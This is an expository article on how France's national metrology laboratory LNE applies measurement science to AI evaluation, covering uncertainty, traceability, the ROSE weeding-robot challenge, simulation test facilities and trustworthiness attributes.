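# LNE's metrological approach to measuring AI performance and trustworthiness

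## LNE and the measurement principles it applies to AI

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. It leads French work in metrology, the science of measurement and its application. It coordinates a network of ten laboratories that maintain the country's reference standards for mass, time, temperature and other quantities, according to LNE's *Rapport recherche 2025* (2025). LNE is legally a public industrial and commercial body, a state establishment that sells services, and it answers to the economy ministry. The whole LNE group has nearly 1,000 staff, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025).

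LNE began evaluating AI systems in 2008. Guillaume Avrin, then head of its AI evaluation department, told the French magazine ActuIA in about 2021 that it had carried out more than 950 evaluations, in areas including speech transcription, translation, image recognition and robotics. Agnès Delaborde had succeeded him by January 2024. LNE also takes part in INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation created in February 2025.

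Avrin (2023), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, describes two generic ways to evaluate an AI system: auditing and testing. Auditors examine evidence of how developers made the system, such as records of the training data, while testers run the system and examine its output. LNE mostly uses testing, and its standard method is the input-output test, in which the tester presents the system with a set of stimuli and compares each response with a reference, usually the correct answer. To support such tests, Avrin calls for metrics that give repeatable numbers, test environments that resemble the real conditions of use, and shared events such as competitions, where developers can compare their systems.

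### Delaborde's argument

On 17 October 2024, Delaborde spoke to the directors of the world's national metrology institutes at a meeting of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the intergovernmental organisation for measurement standards. Her slides, Delaborde (2024), *Enhancing control of generative AI through metrology*, consist largely of questions. She had answered several of them that January in a talk to the French Academy of Technologies, which appears in Grenon (2024), *Métrologie appliquée au numérique et à l'innovation*, with talks by her LNE colleagues Félicien Schopfer and Nicolas Fischer. She later gave a French version of the October talk that covers AI in general. Its slides, Delaborde, *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, are undated, but the programme entry, Delaborde (2025), *IA en métrologie et métrologie de l'IA*, lists the talk at a seminar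 on AI in mechanical engineering on 4 June 2025.

The argument starts from the need to certify AI products, which arises from the EU's AI Act and from separate rules for robots, medical devices and aircraft. Certifiers need performance figures they can rely on.

In the French slides, Delaborde writes that AI evaluation rests on methods that people often consider empirical and subjective, and that accumulate uncontrolled uncertainties. The slides include no survey or failed test to support this. By "empirical" she presumably means something closer to "improvised", since every measurement is an experiment. The criticism about uncertainties is more serious, because an evaluator who does not know how far off a figure might be cannot say whether a product meets a legal limit.

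Metrologists have long dealt with this problem for scales, thermometers and clocks, so AI evaluators should adopt their principles. Those principles were developed for physical quantities, and whether they also apply to software needs checking. Delaborde does this by listing seven principles and noting an open question or a gap for each.

### Units, calibration and traceability

The standard definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a publication of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations make up. The third edition is JCGM (2012). A bag of sugar on a shop scale shows how the definitions work in the ordinary case. For AI, take a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, and the usual metric for it, the word error rate:

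word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. With 60 wrong words, 25 missing and 15 added against a transcript of 1,000 words, the rate is 100/1,000, or 10%.

In this comparison, the recogniser corresponds to the sugar and the test bench to the scale. The bench consists of the recordings, the correct transcripts and the program that counts the errors. A metrologist's questions are mostly about the bench, and the error rate can be measured very well even when the recogniser is very bad.

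A unit is a quantity that people adopt by convention so that they can compare any other quantity of the same kind with it. A 1.002 kg bag has 1.002 times the mass of a kilogram wherever it is weighed. Delaborde asks which units and performance criteria could apply to AI. Her slides use "performance" to cover function, safety, energy use, cost, ease of use and more. She says in Grenon that the International System of Units has no unit for AI performance, and that evaluators do not agree on the criteria already in use. The OECD keeps a catalogue of metrics, but in her view they do not work for every application and can be hard to interpret.

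The word error rate has a unit, the number 1, because JCGM treats counts and ratios of like quantities as "quantities of dimension one". Sharing a unit doesn't guarantee that two quantities can be compared, because quantities with the same dimension need not be of the same kind. A friction factor and a Mach number are both plain numbers, but ranking one against the other would be meaningless. Similarly, a 10% error rate on newsreaders is not directly comparable with a 10% error rate on radio traffic from a helicopter.

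The difficulty lies in the measurand, the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod, which is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, someone measuring it in a warmer room applies a correction. But no accepted formula converts an error rate measured on clean studio speech into one for speech on a noisy street.

Calibration means establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known reference values. To calibrate a scale, a technician puts certified masses on it, notes the reading for each, and works out the correction. Machine-learning engineers use the word differently, for how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Delaborde first asks whether to test an AI system at all, since one might instead prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. She replies in Grenon that formal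 proof is still a research subject and may not satisfy everything that industrial regulation requires, whereas a test yields a valid score. Her only remark on calibrating a software test bench is that the physical parts of a mechanical bench are easier to calibrate than a simulation model.

Calibrating the error count for the recogniser is simple. Testers can plant a known number of errors in a transcript and check that the scoring program finds them all. It is much harder to establish whether the recordings represent the speech the recogniser will process in use, and there is no certified reference to compare them with. Simulated tests have the same weakness. Avrin told ActuIA that a simulation always simplifies reality, so testers have to trade realism against the number of situations they cover.

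Traceability makes the shop's kilogram the same as everyone else's. JCGM's entry on metrological traceability requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty", between a result and a reference. For the sugar, the chain runs from the shop scale to the technician's masses, then to a calibration laboratory and a national standard. In France, LNE is at the top of this chain. LNE reports that its measurements for an international comparison of kilograms in 2024 had an uncertainty of 3.7 parts in 100 million, or about 37 millionths of a gram per kilogram.

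The recogniser's traceability chain has one link, from the error count to the correct transcripts, which are made by people who listened to the recordings. Avrin describes ways to check such people's work, for example by computing how often they agree with one another, but agreement among listeners does not calibrate their work against a better-known reference. Delaborde asks which reference methods could extend the chain, and says the field has not settled on any because applications and contexts of use differ so much. She also asks whether to evaluate a system as a whole or as a set of subsystems. A dictation device makes mistakes because of its microphone and noise filter as well as its recogniser, so the error rate of one part is not the error rate of the device.

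### Uncertainty, accuracy and precision

Measurement uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured, given what is known. For example, a measurement of sugar might be reported as 1.002 kg ± 0.002 kg. In Grenon, Fischer, who heads LNE's department for data science and uncertainty, calls uncertainty and traceability the two pillars of metrology. The standard procedure is to model the measurement mathematically, estimate the uncertainty from each source (the operator, the surroundings, the instrument), and use the model to calculate the uncertainty of the result.

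This works only if the tester can list the sources. Delaborde asks what the influence factors are (the conditions that affect the result but are not what is being measured) and what the operating domain is (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work). Testers know that lighting strongly affects a smart camera, so they can allow for it. But most of the time, she says, nobody knows exactly which factors matter. A tester of speech recognisers would start with background noise, accent and microphone, but could not know that the list was complete.

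Avrin told ActuIA that a person passes a driving test in thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. For Avrin, the difficulty is setting the right size of test by choosing which factors to vary and in what steps, rather than the "black box" inside the vehicle, which people often blame.

JCGM defines accuracy as the closeness between a measured value and a true value, and precision as the closeness between repeated measurements. A scale that shows 1.010 kg three times in a row for a certified 1 kg weight is precise but inaccurate. Precision is called repeatability when the procedure, operator, instrument and place stay the same over a short time, and reproducibility when the place, operator and instrument change. JCGM does not allow accuracy to have a numerical value, whereas machine-learning engineers use the word for a metric, the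 percentage of right answers.

The concept of precision applies to AI fairly easily. LNE can run the recogniser again on the same recordings, another laboratory can do the same on its own machines, and the two can compare their results. A deterministic program, however, will return the same 10% every time, which is no evidence that 10% is correct.

For that, the tester needs reference values, which are accepted values to compare a result with. Delaborde's slide has only "Reference values?" under this heading. Speech is an easier case because most listeners agree about most words. She told the Academy that one can sometimes show that a chatbot's answer is false, but that it is tricky to establish that an answer is good. The recogniser would pose the same problem if its users wanted a summary of the meeting instead of a transcript, because there are many good summaries. Tobias Schäffter of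 PTB, the German metrology institute, spoke about reference data for AI at the same meeting of directors, as BIPM reported in *Intelligence artificielle et métrologie* (2024).

### New technology and conformity assessment

The last two items on Delaborde's list are duties of a laboratory more than properties of a measurement. One is to adapt to technological change. Metrologists do this slowly, whereas a vendor can replace a speech recogniser overnight. The international system began with three base units in 1875 and now has seven, which have all been based on constants of nature only since 2018. Delaborde says that metrologists lack hindsight about AI, and she suggests borrowing good practice from other fields where it generalises well enough. The October 2024 slides list sufficiently general methods and reference values as a requirement, but the same line ends with a question mark in the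 2025 version.

Delaborde's colleagues at LNE applied existing standards for certifying machine safety systems with programmable components to AI-based safety components, to see whether these could be certified. Her answer in Grenon is "yes… and no". The components could pass under a literal reading of the standards, but when the team considered what is peculiar to AI, it found that many checkpoints were missing. She does not say which components or which checkpoints, so this is an anecdote, but it is still worrying because the standards were too easy to pass.

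Conformity assessment means deciding whether a product meets stated requirements. Suppose an inspector weighs a bag that should hold at least 1 kg, and the scale shows 0.999 kg with an uncertainty of 0.002 kg. The bag may or may not be underweight. Similarly, if a hospital accepts only recognisers with an error rate of 10% or less, and a test gives 9.6% with no stated uncertainty, the hospital cannot tell how confident to be that the true error rate is within the limit.

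Delaborde describes the framework for AI as still emerging, with reference values and methods missing. The AI Act does not supply them. In answer to an audience question at the Academy, she said that its requirements on matters such as reliability and transparency did not specify anything to measure. The detail was to come from harmonised standards, which the European Commission had asked a standards body to write. LNE was seeking accreditation for some of its AI tests under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.

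### Metrology or careful testing?

Without a unit, a calibrated bench or reference values, AI evaluation could be considered careful testing rather than measurement. JCGM's vocabulary gives this objection some support, because measurement presupposes a calibrated measuring system and traceability requires an established hierarchy of calibrations. The test of the speech recogniser has a defined metric, a written procedure and repeated runs, but it has no such hierarchy, and only the error counter in its bench can be calibrated.

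But metrologists also accept results that have no unit. For example, a conventional procedure defines Rockwell C hardness, and a result such as 43.5 HRC is a number with a reference to that procedure. Engineers can rank materials by hardness, although the differences and ratios between the numbers have no physical meaning. Other results refer to a reference material, as when laboratories report the hormone lutropin in blood against a standard preparation from the World Health Organization.

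Avrin himself compares AI evaluation to hardness testing. He told ActuIA that engineers test a material's hardness when they cannot calculate it from the chemical composition, and that evaluators of a black-box AI system must likewise rely on experiments. He describes a "soft" metrology, more functional than quantitative and focused more on robustness than on performance. He also proposes reference databases for common kinds of data, set up by someone other than the developer, which he calls "standards for AI". A shared set of recordings with agreed transcripts could serve speech recognition much as the WHO preparation serves hormone tests.

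This answers the objection about units but not the one about references, because hardness laboratories have an agreed procedure and AI evaluators, by Delaborde's own account, mostly do not. A standards committee could produce one, but it would make error rates comparable only on the committee's own recordings. A buyer with different speakers and different noise would still have to work out how far the figure applies.

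Delaborde does not claim to have closed the gap. Her last slide in October 2024 reads, in part, "Many research questions, but immediate economic and regulatory needs". Those needs are a sound reason to start with the parts that already work, because certifiers will have to decide about products anyway, and a figure from a documented test with known gaps is better than one from an undocumented test. But the chain of calibrations is still missing, so a laboratory that called its error rates traceable today would be claiming too much.

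Metrologists are revising their own terms, and some of the changes bear on AI. The third edition of the vocabulary excludes from measurement any property without a magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. Many AI outputs have no magnitude either, such as the label "dog" on a photograph or a single word in a transcript, although the number of wrong labels or words is a count and can therefore be measured. The draft fourth edition treats such properties at greater length, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). JCGM's working group on uncertainty also held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology. Metrologists themselves still disagree about the definition of measurement uncertainty. The working group wanted to redefine it as the doubt that remains after a measurement, but the group in charge of the vocabulary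 could not agree, and the latest draft keeps the old definition.

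## Uncertainty and reproducibility in LNE's tests

In LNE's work on AI, "uncertainty" can refer to a model's output or to its test score. A neural network that estimates a patient's blood pressure is a measuring instrument, and its reading has an uncertainty, for example 128 mmHg ± 6 mmHg. When a laboratory tests that network on 400 patients, it is measuring the network, and the resulting score has its own uncertainty. Delaborde's French slides cover the two cases under separate headings, "AI for metrology" and "metrology for AI".

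### AI as a measuring instrument

LNE uses neural networks, programs whose numerical settings are tuned on examples, in its own measurements. One measures particles of titanium dioxide, a suspected health hazard in food and cosmetics. European rules require laboratories to check whether the average size of several hundred particles is above or below 100 nanometres. People used to outline the particles in microscope images by hand or with ordinary image software, which was tedious because particles overlap and clump. The network now outlines them and measures their diameters, as Fischer explained in Grenon.

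A neural network used in a measurement replaces the equation metrologists normally use to calculate the result. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, make this point for the National Physical Laboratory, LNE's British counterpart, and add that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. Unlike an equation from physics, however, a network with millions of parameters does not show how an error in each input affects the result.

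Fischer listed several sources of uncertainty in such networks. The training sample may be too small (he asked whether 2,000 particles are enough), the instrument that took the images has its own errors, the designer chose one architecture among many, and new images may be corrupted or unlike anything in the training data. LNE has concentrated on the uncertainty of the input data and what Fischer calls repeatability, which it considers decisive.

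The direct way to find the effect of a noisy input is the Monte Carlo method, which involves adding random noise to an image thousands of times, running every version through the network, and looking at the spread of the answers. This can take too much computation for a large network. A common shortcut is to assume that the answers follow a bell curve and estimate only its centre and width, but Fischer said that this works poorly in practice. The problem is that a network can change the shape of the distribution. For example, one common building block turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an input of 0 ± 1 comes out as exactly zero half the time, which doesn't fit a bell curve.

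*Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks* (Monchot, Coquelin, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture of bell curves instead. It splits a wide curve into narrower ones, which the network distorts much less, and the pieces can add up to a lopsided or two-peaked result. A measure of the distance between distributions controls the splitting, and the paper derives guarantees that the estimate converges. In tests on a wide range of datasets and networks, the method gave highly accurate distributions with a reasonable amount of computation compared with Monte Carlo. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact results for one basic type of network. These methods can measure how much noise in an image affects the network's answer, but not whether the network learned the right thing.

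Fischer uses "repeatability" to mean how much the answer for the same image would change if the developer trained the network again, which is narrower than the general definition. Ideally one would train the network 1,000 or 10,000 times and compare the answers, but at three days per training, 1,000 trainings would occupy one machine for about eight years. LNE instead starts from one solution found by Monte Carlo and searches the solutions around it, which avoids most of the retraining. This local search could miss distant solutions, and Fischer gave no figures for how closely it matches full retraining. He also said that LNE still had to develop a framework covering all the sources of uncertainty together.

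LNE is also a partner in Qumphy, a European metrology project running from 2023 to 2026. EURAMET's *Uncertainty quantification for machine learning models applied to photoplethysmography signals* lists the national institutes of Germany, the United Kingdom and other countries as other partners. In photoplethysmography, a clip on the patient's finger sends infrared light into the skin and records the light that returns as the blood pulses. Doctors cannot read blood pressure directly from this signal, so they depend on algorithms. According to the project's website, QUMPHY, no regulations specify how to measure these algorithms' performance or state their uncertainty.

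The project's two test problems are estimating blood pressure and detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to Delaborde's slides, the partners feed the signal to various models in three forms (raw, as an image, or as features chosen by specialists) and compare several ways of estimating uncertainty. One of these, the deep ensemble, trains several networks and estimates uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. The partners check the uncertainty estimates with metrics such as interval coverage. If a network gives 95% intervals for blood pressure, about 95% of them should contain the patient's actual pressure.

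That check is a test of an AI system, so it needs reference values. In Qumphy these come from ordinary blood-pressure monitors, which also have errors. If the monitor is off by a few mmHg, a well-calibrated interval will sometimes not contain the monitor's reading.

### The uncertainty of a test score

The following figures are an illustration, not an LNE result. Suppose a system gets 360 of 400 test items right, an accuracy of 0.90 in the machine-learning sense. A different 400 items would have given a slightly different figure. The standard uncertainty from this sampling is

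√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

Suppose also that some of the reference labels are doubtful, and the tester estimates that this adds an independent standard uncertainty of 0.02. Metrologists combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the root:

√(0.015² + 0.02²) = 0.025

They then usually multiply by a coverage factor of 2, which gives an interval with a confidence level of roughly 95%. The result is 0.90 ± 0.05.

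The tester can also use this calculation to decide where to spend money. Doubling the test to 800 items would only reduce the interval to about ± 0.045, while halving the uncertainty in the labels would reduce it to about ± 0.036. But the calculation assumes that the items are drawn independently from the conditions of use. If all 400 photographs showed one row of beans on one sunny morning, the formula would give far too narrow an interval.

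Suppose a second system scores 0.93 on a separate sample of 400. The standard uncertainty of the difference, from sampling alone, is about 0.02, so the expanded uncertainty is about 0.04. The difference is only 0.03, so the test does not show which system is better.

Testing both systems on the same 400 items can give a more precise comparison, because items that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference. If the second system corrects 16 of the first one's errors and makes 4 new ones, its lead is still 0.03, but the expanded uncertainty falls to about 0.02, so the lead is distinguishable from chance. The gain depends on the systems making similar mistakes. If they had no errors in common, the expanded uncertainty would be about 0.04 again. The effect of doubtful labels also partly cancels, because both systems are scored against the same labels.

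### The ROSE Challenge

Outdoors, a tester cannot give two machines exactly the same test items, especially when the machines destroy them. LNE faced this problem in the ROSE Challenge, a competition for weeding robots that ran from 2018 to 2021. French ministries and the national research agency launched it under a plan to halve pesticide use. Four teams (BIPBIP, PEAD, ROSEAU and Weedelec) competed on a four-hectare field at Montoldre in central France, and LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE evaluated them. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Régnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) is the main account of the challenge.

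The robots had to weed within the crop row, a strip 10 cm wide centred on the line of seeds, where a mistake can kill the crop. The crops were maize, with 15 cm between plants, and beans, with 7 to 8 cm. The organisers sowed weeds at 27 seeds per metre of row, using two species that spread sideways, wild mustard and chamomile, and two that grow upright, ryegrass and goosefoot. The organisers weeded the space between the rows themselves and kept a plot with conventional chemical weeding as a reference.

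The evaluators split the job into three tasks. In the detection task, every robot drove along the same strip without weeding. The teams went in random order, all within a short time so that the weather stayed similar. Each robot took at least five images per metre and automatically marked the weeds and crops in them. The team handed over the images and markings soon afterwards.

Human experts then marked 250 images drawn at random from the collection, and their markings served as the reference. They outlined each visible plant and recorded whether it was a weed or a crop, its growth stage and, where possible, its species. LNE's software proposed outlines, which the experts corrected. For each combination of team and plant type, two experts independently marked 10% of the images so that the organisers could compare the two sets of markings.

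A program paired each plant the robot had found with at most one plant in the reference, choosing the pairing with the least mismatch in pixels. It then calculated the estimated global error rate (EGER):

EGER = (C + FA + O) / N

C is the penalty for confusing weeds with crops, FA the penalty for detecting plants that are not there, O the penalty for missing plants, and N the number of plants in the reference. Each confusion adds 2 points and each other error adds 1. If the reference contains 100 plants, a robot that confuses 4, detects 5 that are not there and misses 6 scores (8 + 5 + 6)/100, or 19%.

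This metric penalises mistaking a crop for a weed as much as the reverse, although only the first mistake leads a robot to destroy the crop. And because the experts marked only what was visible in each robot's own images, a robot with a poor camera would not be penalised for missing plants that its images didn't show. The other tasks partly compensate for these weaknesses, since they count what happened to the plants.

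To test the tool without the detector in the weeding task, the evaluators put a coloured plastic disc at the foot of each plant, yellow for weeds and blue for crops, so that any robot could tell them apart. To make the plots equally hard, they repeated fixed patterns of one, two or three marked weeds between neighbouring crop plants, with rules for how many were within 3 cm of a crop. They measured the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crops preserved.

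For the overall task, each robot worked on 23 metres of row without discs and had to detect, decide and weed by itself. The choice of day mattered because some robots cannot detect very small weeds and some tools struggle with large ones. The evaluators counted plants before and after the last run and again about three days later. In October 2020, they also tried measures of working speed, energy use and degree of automation.

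People made all these counts, so the organisers trained them, for instance on the smallest weed to include. Two people counted independently, and if they differed by more than 10%, a third decided. Disagreements within that limit make the result much less precise for a weak robot than for a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that each count could be 5% too high or too low. The share of weeds destroyed would then lie between about 78% and 82% for a robot that reduces 100 weeds to 20, but between about 12% and 28% for one that leaves 80 of the 100.

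Many other conditions could affect the results. Régnier and colleagues distinguish those the organisers could control from those they could only record:

| Influence factor | Treatment | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Density and layout of crops and weeds | Controlled | Sowing to a plan, images before the test |
| Each team's planned operations on its plot | Controlled | Description before the test |
| Growth stage of the plants | Recorded | Daily images |
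| Temperature, humidity and wind | Recorded | Daily readings |
| Light and solar radiation | Recorded | Daily readings |
| Soil moisture and temperature, leaf wetness, evaporation | Recorded | Daily readings |
| Clay content of the soil | Recorded | One analysis before the first evaluation |

Controlling a factor makes the comparison between teams fairer, but recording one helps only if somebody knows how it changes the score. This became a problem in 2020, when the pandemic moved the campaign from May and June to October. According to the paper, the different weather made the results harder to interpret. The four robots could still be compared with one another, but it was much harder to tell whether a robot had improved since the year before, which was one purpose of repeating the campaign.

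The ROSE organisers validated the method mainly through two dry runs, in 2018 and 2019, before the three official campaigns. They tested and corrected the protocol and the comparison software, changed details such as the density of weeds, and agreed the tasks and metrics with the teams. These steps show that the procedure is workable and that competitors accepted it. Régnier and colleagues report no repeated trial of the same robot and no uncertainty for a robot's score, so their results don't show whether a robot would get the same score twice. A repeat would need a fresh plot, since a robot cannot pull up the same weed again. The organisers used repetition to check only the human part of the measurement, the counting and the labelling.

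### METRICS

LNE then coordinated METRICS, an EU project with 17 partners that extended the method to four competitions. ACRE continued the work on weeding, HEART-MET tested robots that assist people at home, RAMI inspection robots, and ADAPT robots that assemble parts. The field campaigns evaluated more than 50 robots, according to the project's final report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, *Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International CompetitionS*. In a July 2022 campaign, four underwater robots dealt with a simulated oil leak in a basin at La Spezia, Italy.

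The common method keeps ROSE's division between testing parts and testing the whole, which came from an earlier European project, RoCKIn. A functionality benchmark tests one ability as independently of the rest of the robot as possible. The coloured discs, for example, were used to test weeding tools in this way. A task benchmark tests a complete job, where the result also depends on how well the parts work together. A robot can do well on every functionality and still fail the task, for example if its detector is accurate but too slow for its weeding tool.

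METRICS also ran each competition in two forms. Robots performed in the field, and the organisers then used the data collected there for "cascade" campaigns, in which teams took part remotely with only their software. Every team in a cascade campaign gets identical items, so the comparison has the same advantage as one based on the 400 shared items above, and another laboratory can repeat it years later. Virginie Barbosa, who coordinated the project, told LNE's research magazine that virtual tests of AI components are easier to run under reproducible conditions, but that physical tests are obviously needed. A laboratory cannot use recorded images to test a weeding tool, or to find out what the robot would have seen if it had steered differently.

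ACRE added a second site with different soil, at Cornaredo in Italy, to validate the protocols. Using a second site is a step towards testing reproducibility in the metrological sense. CORDIS lists repeatability and reproducibility among the project's main challenges, but gives no figure for how far scores varied between sites or runs. The pandemic also severely limited the dry runs.

### Digital twins and the LE.IA facilities

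Unlike a recording, a simulation can react to the robot, and the tester can change one condition while keeping the rest fixed. LNE used simulation in ULTIMATE, a European project led by Thales that finished in 2025 and concerned hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with expert rules or knowledge of physics. One system was to reason about hazards where people and robots share a workshop, and another was to coordinate robots that sort and carry objects, according to CORDIS's *mUlti-Level Trustworthiness to IMprove the Adoption of hybrid arTificial intelligence*.

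LNE's team used video of a real situation to build a digital twin, a virtual copy of the scene. Daniel Caon, who ran the project at LNE, said in LNE's 2025 research report that they could vary the intensity, direction and colour of the lighting, as well as the human operator's appearance, gestures and movements. ROSE's organisers could only record the lighting, but the digital twin let LNE's team control it and so find out how much it mattered.

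The workshop data, published as LNE's *ULTIMATE WORKSHOP UC SYNTHETIC DATASET V1* (2025), contain scenes with robots, two humans and three depth cameras. They cover seven poses, two normal activities and four dangerous situations. A laboratory could hardly stage the dangerous situations repeatedly with real people. The human movements come from motion capture of real people, to make them more natural. But a limited set of captured movements cannot include everything a tired or distracted worker might do, and a robot may respond differently to a rendered person than to a real one.

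LNE's test facilities for AI, called LE.IA, show the same trade-off. LE.IA Simulation, launched in 2023, is entirely virtual. Testers can adjust textures, lighting, shadows and collisions, as agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Simulation* describes, and they can repeat a scenario as often as they like. LE.IA Action, which was still to come in May 2024 according to DirectIndustry (2024), is for testing the real system in a real setting with movable scenery. It offers more realism but covers far fewer situations.

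LE.IA Immersion, which opened that month, sits between them. A real robot moves on a treadmill in front of a 300° screen while cameras track it, and the simulator updates the projected scene to match. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2023) calls this the best possible compromise between covering many situations and being realistic. It includes the robot's real body and cameras, which pure simulation leaves out, but it adds conditions that exist nowhere else because the robot's camera films a projection. A depth sensor would presumably measure the distance to the screen instead of to a projected car. The bench can replace a real sensor's output with a computed one, according to agrifoodTEF's *AI performance evaluation based on mixed testing environments*, but then that sensor is no longer part of the test.

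The simulator therefore needs testing too. Régnier worked on this in PRISSMA, a French project on automated vehicles. The project's *Methodology, procedures and protocols for evaluation of applications and virtual test facilities*, by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, covers how to evaluate both the virtual facilities and the systems tested in them. The basic check is to run the same system in matching real and simulated conditions and compare the scores.

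The number of real trials limits how precisely simulation can be checked against reality. If the system from the earlier illustration scored 0.90 over a million simulated scenes, the sampling uncertainty would be only 0.0003. But 400 real trials would have a standard uncertainty of about 0.015, so the comparison could miss a gap of up to about 0.03 between simulation and reality. Running more simulated scenes would not reduce that figure. The laboratory would have to include it in the uncertainty of its simulated scores or run more field trials.

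## Dividing trustworthiness into attributes that can be assessed

A single score, even with its uncertainty stated, is rarely enough to decide whether to use an AI system. The carmaker Renault had a system for inspecting welds and already knew the idea was feasible, but quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where a human operator checked the welds, especially critical ones, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*. An error rate alone would not have shown whether the system could cope with poor lighting or detect that a weld wasn't visible.

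Renault's system was the first end-to-end trial of the methods of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI in critical systems such as aircraft and cars. The state-funded programme ran from 2021 to September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*. LNE's Delaborde worked on the programme's method for assessing trustworthiness.

Delaborde (2022), in *Can we measure trust?*, a talk at a workshop on AI safety, started from thirteen adjectives describing a trustworthy AI, from "safe" to "auditable". She said that scores and methods exist for some attributes, such as accuracy and reliability, but that others, including safety, auditability and absence of bias, are "not fully defined yet". In her view, a full definition lets the developer know what matters and how to check it, and lets an outside inspector know exactly what to look at. Neither can assess whether an AI system that inspects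 welds is "free of bias" until someone specifies, for example, which types of weld should have equal error rates.

Her answer to the question in the title was roughly no, because many aspects of trust are subjective or vague. She proposed assessing trustworthiness instead, by combining quantitative and qualitative factors.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) developed this proposal. Its eight authors came from Thales, IRT SystemX, LNE, the research agency CEA and the car supplier Valeo, so it presents Confiance.ai's method rather than LNE's position.

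The paper defines trust as a person's willingness to depend on something, which is partly subjective. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and assessors estimate it from evidence. The paper uses a draft international standard's definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The reluctance of Renault's managers was a lack of trust, which a survey could record, but neither reluctance nor enthusiasm would be evidence of the system's quality.

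Mattioli and colleagues then argue that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense. They define measurement as comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has no such reference. Each attribute can still be rated on a scale, which may be numerical (like an error rate), ordinal (like "low, medium, high"), or nominal (categories in no particular order).

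This definition of measurement is narrower than the one in the metrologists' own vocabulary, which also accepts a procedure as the reference, as it does for hardness. Taken literally, it would also rule out the word error rate, since a proportion of wrong words isn't really a physical property. The definition of trustworthiness gives a better reason for excluding trustworthiness, because stakeholders have different expectations and two people who assess the same system may therefore be assessing different things. By contrast, engineers could agree on a procedure for hardness because they wanted to know roughly the same thing about steel.

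### Lists of attributes

There are many ways to divide up trustworthiness. Delaborde's 2022 slides showed a European Commission expert group's checklist with seven main headings and the EU aviation safety agency's scheme with four. At the same workshop, Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) sorted attributes by engineering discipline. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024), a later Confiance.ai review without an LNE author, used six "macro-attributes", each made up of other attributes. Delaborde's October 2024 slides included two more lists.

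| List | What it divides | Parts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattioli and colleagues, 2022 | Trustworthiness | Algorithms; human–AI interaction; safety and cybersecurity; software and systems; data and knowledge | Showing which engineers deal with each attribute |
| Mattioli and colleagues, 2023 | Trustworthiness | Technology; interaction; ethics; trust intermediaries | Combining scores into a total |
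| Awadid and colleagues | Trustworthiness | Data quality; dependability; operability; robustness; explainability; human control | Organising a review of metrics |
| Delaborde, facets | Performance | Operational; functional; safety; reliability; responsiveness; energy; interoperability; economic; user-friendliness | Showing how much "performance" can cover |
| Delaborde, challenges | Measurement problems of generative AI | Performance evaluation; interpretability and explainability; bias and ethics; robustness and security; data quality; interoperability; scalability and economy; regulatory compliance | Setting out work for metrologists |

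In the 2023 tree, technology covers properties of the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness, safety and security. Interaction covers usability, explainability and interpretability. Ethics includes fairness, accountability, privacy, environmental impact and compliance with the law. The trust intermediaries are third parties who audit or certify. Some attributes fit in two places. Explainability, for instance, could go under ethics or interaction, and the paper describes the programme's choice as arbitrary.

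That choice can affect the result. Suppose the four branches count equally, and so do the attributes within each branch. Explainability would make up a twelfth of the total as one of three attributes under interaction, but only a twenty-fourth if it joined the five under ethics. Assessors can correct for this with unequal weights if they notice it.

The word "performance" also means different things in different lists. In Delaborde's facets, safety and reliability are parts of performance, while Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Measured characteristics of AI systems* equates performance with the accuracy of a system's outputs. A buyer who reads that a product has "high performance" therefore needs to ask what the seller means.

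Delaborde's eight challenges would make a poor scoring tree, though she didn't offer them as one. For example, regulatory compliance overlaps with the other seven. If a law requires robustness, a total that included both compliance and robustness would count robustness twice.

### Robustness and explainability

Local robustness is an attribute with a usable test. A model M is locally robust at an input x if small changes to x never change its answer:

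for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ, M(x′) = M(x)

Here x′ is an altered version of the input, d measures the distance between two inputs, and δ is the largest change the test allows. A tester could take a photograph of a weld, brighten or darken it within the limit, and check whether the verdict stays the same. After repeating this for many photographs, the tester can use the proportion that pass as a score.

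This test needs no reference values, since it compares the system's answers only with one another. But a program that approves every weld therefore counts as perfectly robust. Robustness is also hard to confirm because the definition requires the verdict to stay the same "for every" alteration. A single changed verdict disproves robustness at x, but even a thousand unchanged verdicts leave other alterations unchecked unless someone can prove the result mathematically.

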